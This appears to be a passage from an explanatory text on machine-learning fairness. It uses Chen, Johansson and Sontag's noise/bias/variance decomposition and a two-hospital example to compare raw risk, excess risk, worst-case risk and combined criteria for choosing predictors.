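A group may be hard to predict because nobody has measured the right things about it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's expected error into noise, bias (the error from a model class that does not fit the group well) and variance (the error from learning from one particular sample). Each part has a different remedy:

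- If groups differ in bias, a more flexible model class may help.
- If they differ in variance, developers can collect more records from the group with the larger variance.
- If they differ in noise, only measuring additional variables can reduce the difference without making the predictions worse for someone.

To distinguish the cases, Chen and colleagues measure how a group's error falls as the number of training records $n$ grows, and fit the curve

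$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited records. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5 for two groups. One has 25 records and $\delta = 0.10$, and the other has 2,500 records and $\delta = 0.19$. Both have an error of 0.20 today. Four times as many records would lower it to 0.15 in the small group but only to 0.195 in the large one, where new variables would help more. Raw risk alone would not reveal this difference. In practice, $\delta$ is hard to estimate, because the first term usually dominates at realistic sample sizes.

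In their 2018 case studies, accuracy in predicting deaths among cancer patients in intensive care varied by as much as 20% between protected groups, such as ethnic groups. They suggest looking for clusters of patients where the groups' errors differ most to identify missing variables. Likewise, in the NHANES survey, the raw estimates of the best achievable loss fell as people completed more of the assessment.

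Subtracting the noise floor can hide such problems. With the blood test alone, the prediction of 21.5 has an excess risk of 2.25 at both hospitals, even though its risk is 3.25 at A and 11.25 at B. Recording age at B would lower the noise floor there by 4, while changing the prediction could lower the risk there by at most 2.25. A manager who saw only the excess risks would have no reason to suggest recording age.

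Excess risk could even fall when a hospital keeps poorer records. If hospital B records age but the model ignores it, the model's excess over the noise floor at B is 6.25. If B stops recording age, the excess drops to 2.25, although the model makes the same errors. Hospital B would then get less weight during training.

Training on raw risk does not solve this problem either. Predicting 22.83 gives the smallest worst-case risk, but it lowers the risk at B from 11.25 to 9.03 by raising the risk at A from 3.25 to 9.03, and the variable is still missing. Chen and colleagues oppose this kind of tradeoff in medicine. They proved that when two groups have different amounts of noise, a model without additional information can have equal expected errors in both only if it is worse than the best possible predictor. Deliberately adding errors for one group is hard to justify when a wrong prediction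 can endanger a patient. They therefore recommend finding the source of the difference before constraining the model.

Their argument supports reporting raw risks and noise floors more than minimizing the largest raw risk. Developers who use excess risk have to estimate each group's noise floor anyway, so they can publish it next to the raw risk. An unusually high noise floor would then be a reason to check what the group's records lack. However, these estimates are often unreliable for small groups, which may be the ones with the poorest records.

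### Combining the criteria

People can set a limit on raw risk and minimize the largest excess among the models that meet it. With a limit of $c$ and reference levels $r_P$, the problem is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \big[R_P(f) - r_P\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_P(f) \le c \;\text{ for every } P$$

For hospitals A and B, the solution depends on the limit.

| Limit on risk | Prediction | Risk at A | Risk at B |
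|---|---|---|---|
| 11.25 or more | 21.5 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 22 | 5 | 10 |
| 9.25 | 22.5 | 7.25 | 9.25 |
| 9.03 | 22.83 | 9.03 | 9.03 |

A loose limit has no effect, and the strictest limit that any prediction can meet gives the same result as worst-case risk. With a limit of 9, no prediction qualifies, so the hospitals need better inputs or must do without the model. The combination makes sense when the limit has its own justification, such as a medical standard. If the hospitals choose the limit arbitrarily, they are just choosing a compromise between the two criteria.

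One can also minimize the average risk while limiting the excess. Agarwal and Zhang describe this as one interpretation of invariant risk minimization, a method for learning from several sources. If hospital A had 80% of the patients, the prediction with the lowest average risk would be 20.6, with an excess of 5.76 at B. Limiting the excess to 4 moves the prediction to 21. This approach suits a hospital group that cares mainly about total error but does not want to neglect a small site.

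If better records are possible, the hospitals could set the reference level at the risk those records would allow. For B, that means subtracting 5, the noise floor with age recorded, instead of 9. Subtracting 1 for A and 5 for B gives a best prediction of 22.17, with risks of 5.69 for A and 9.69 for B. This prevents B's poor records from lowering its weight. But it raises the risk for A's patients, so it is better as a temporary measure while B improves its records.

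The table lists a suitable criterion for each purpose. For criteria that use excess risk, a fixed reference level is better than one that changes with the list of candidates.

| Purpose | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Minimize the total number of errors | Average risk, weighted by the number of cases |
| Meet a safety limit on every distribution | Limit on raw risk |
| Protect groups that already have many errors, when further errors do them more harm | Expected harm, or worst-case risk if nobody can specify the harm |
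| Come close to the best possible predictions everywhere, despite unequal noise | Worst-case excess risk |
| Meet a safety limit and then reduce avoidable errors | Worst-case excess risk, with a limit on raw risk |
| Keep total errors low without neglecting a small group | Average risk, with a limit on excess risk |
| Replace a current model without making any group worse off | Worst-case gain over the current model |
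| Decide which group needs more training records | Estimated fall in each group's error as records are added |
| Decide which group needs better measurements | Raw risks and estimated noise floors, side by side |
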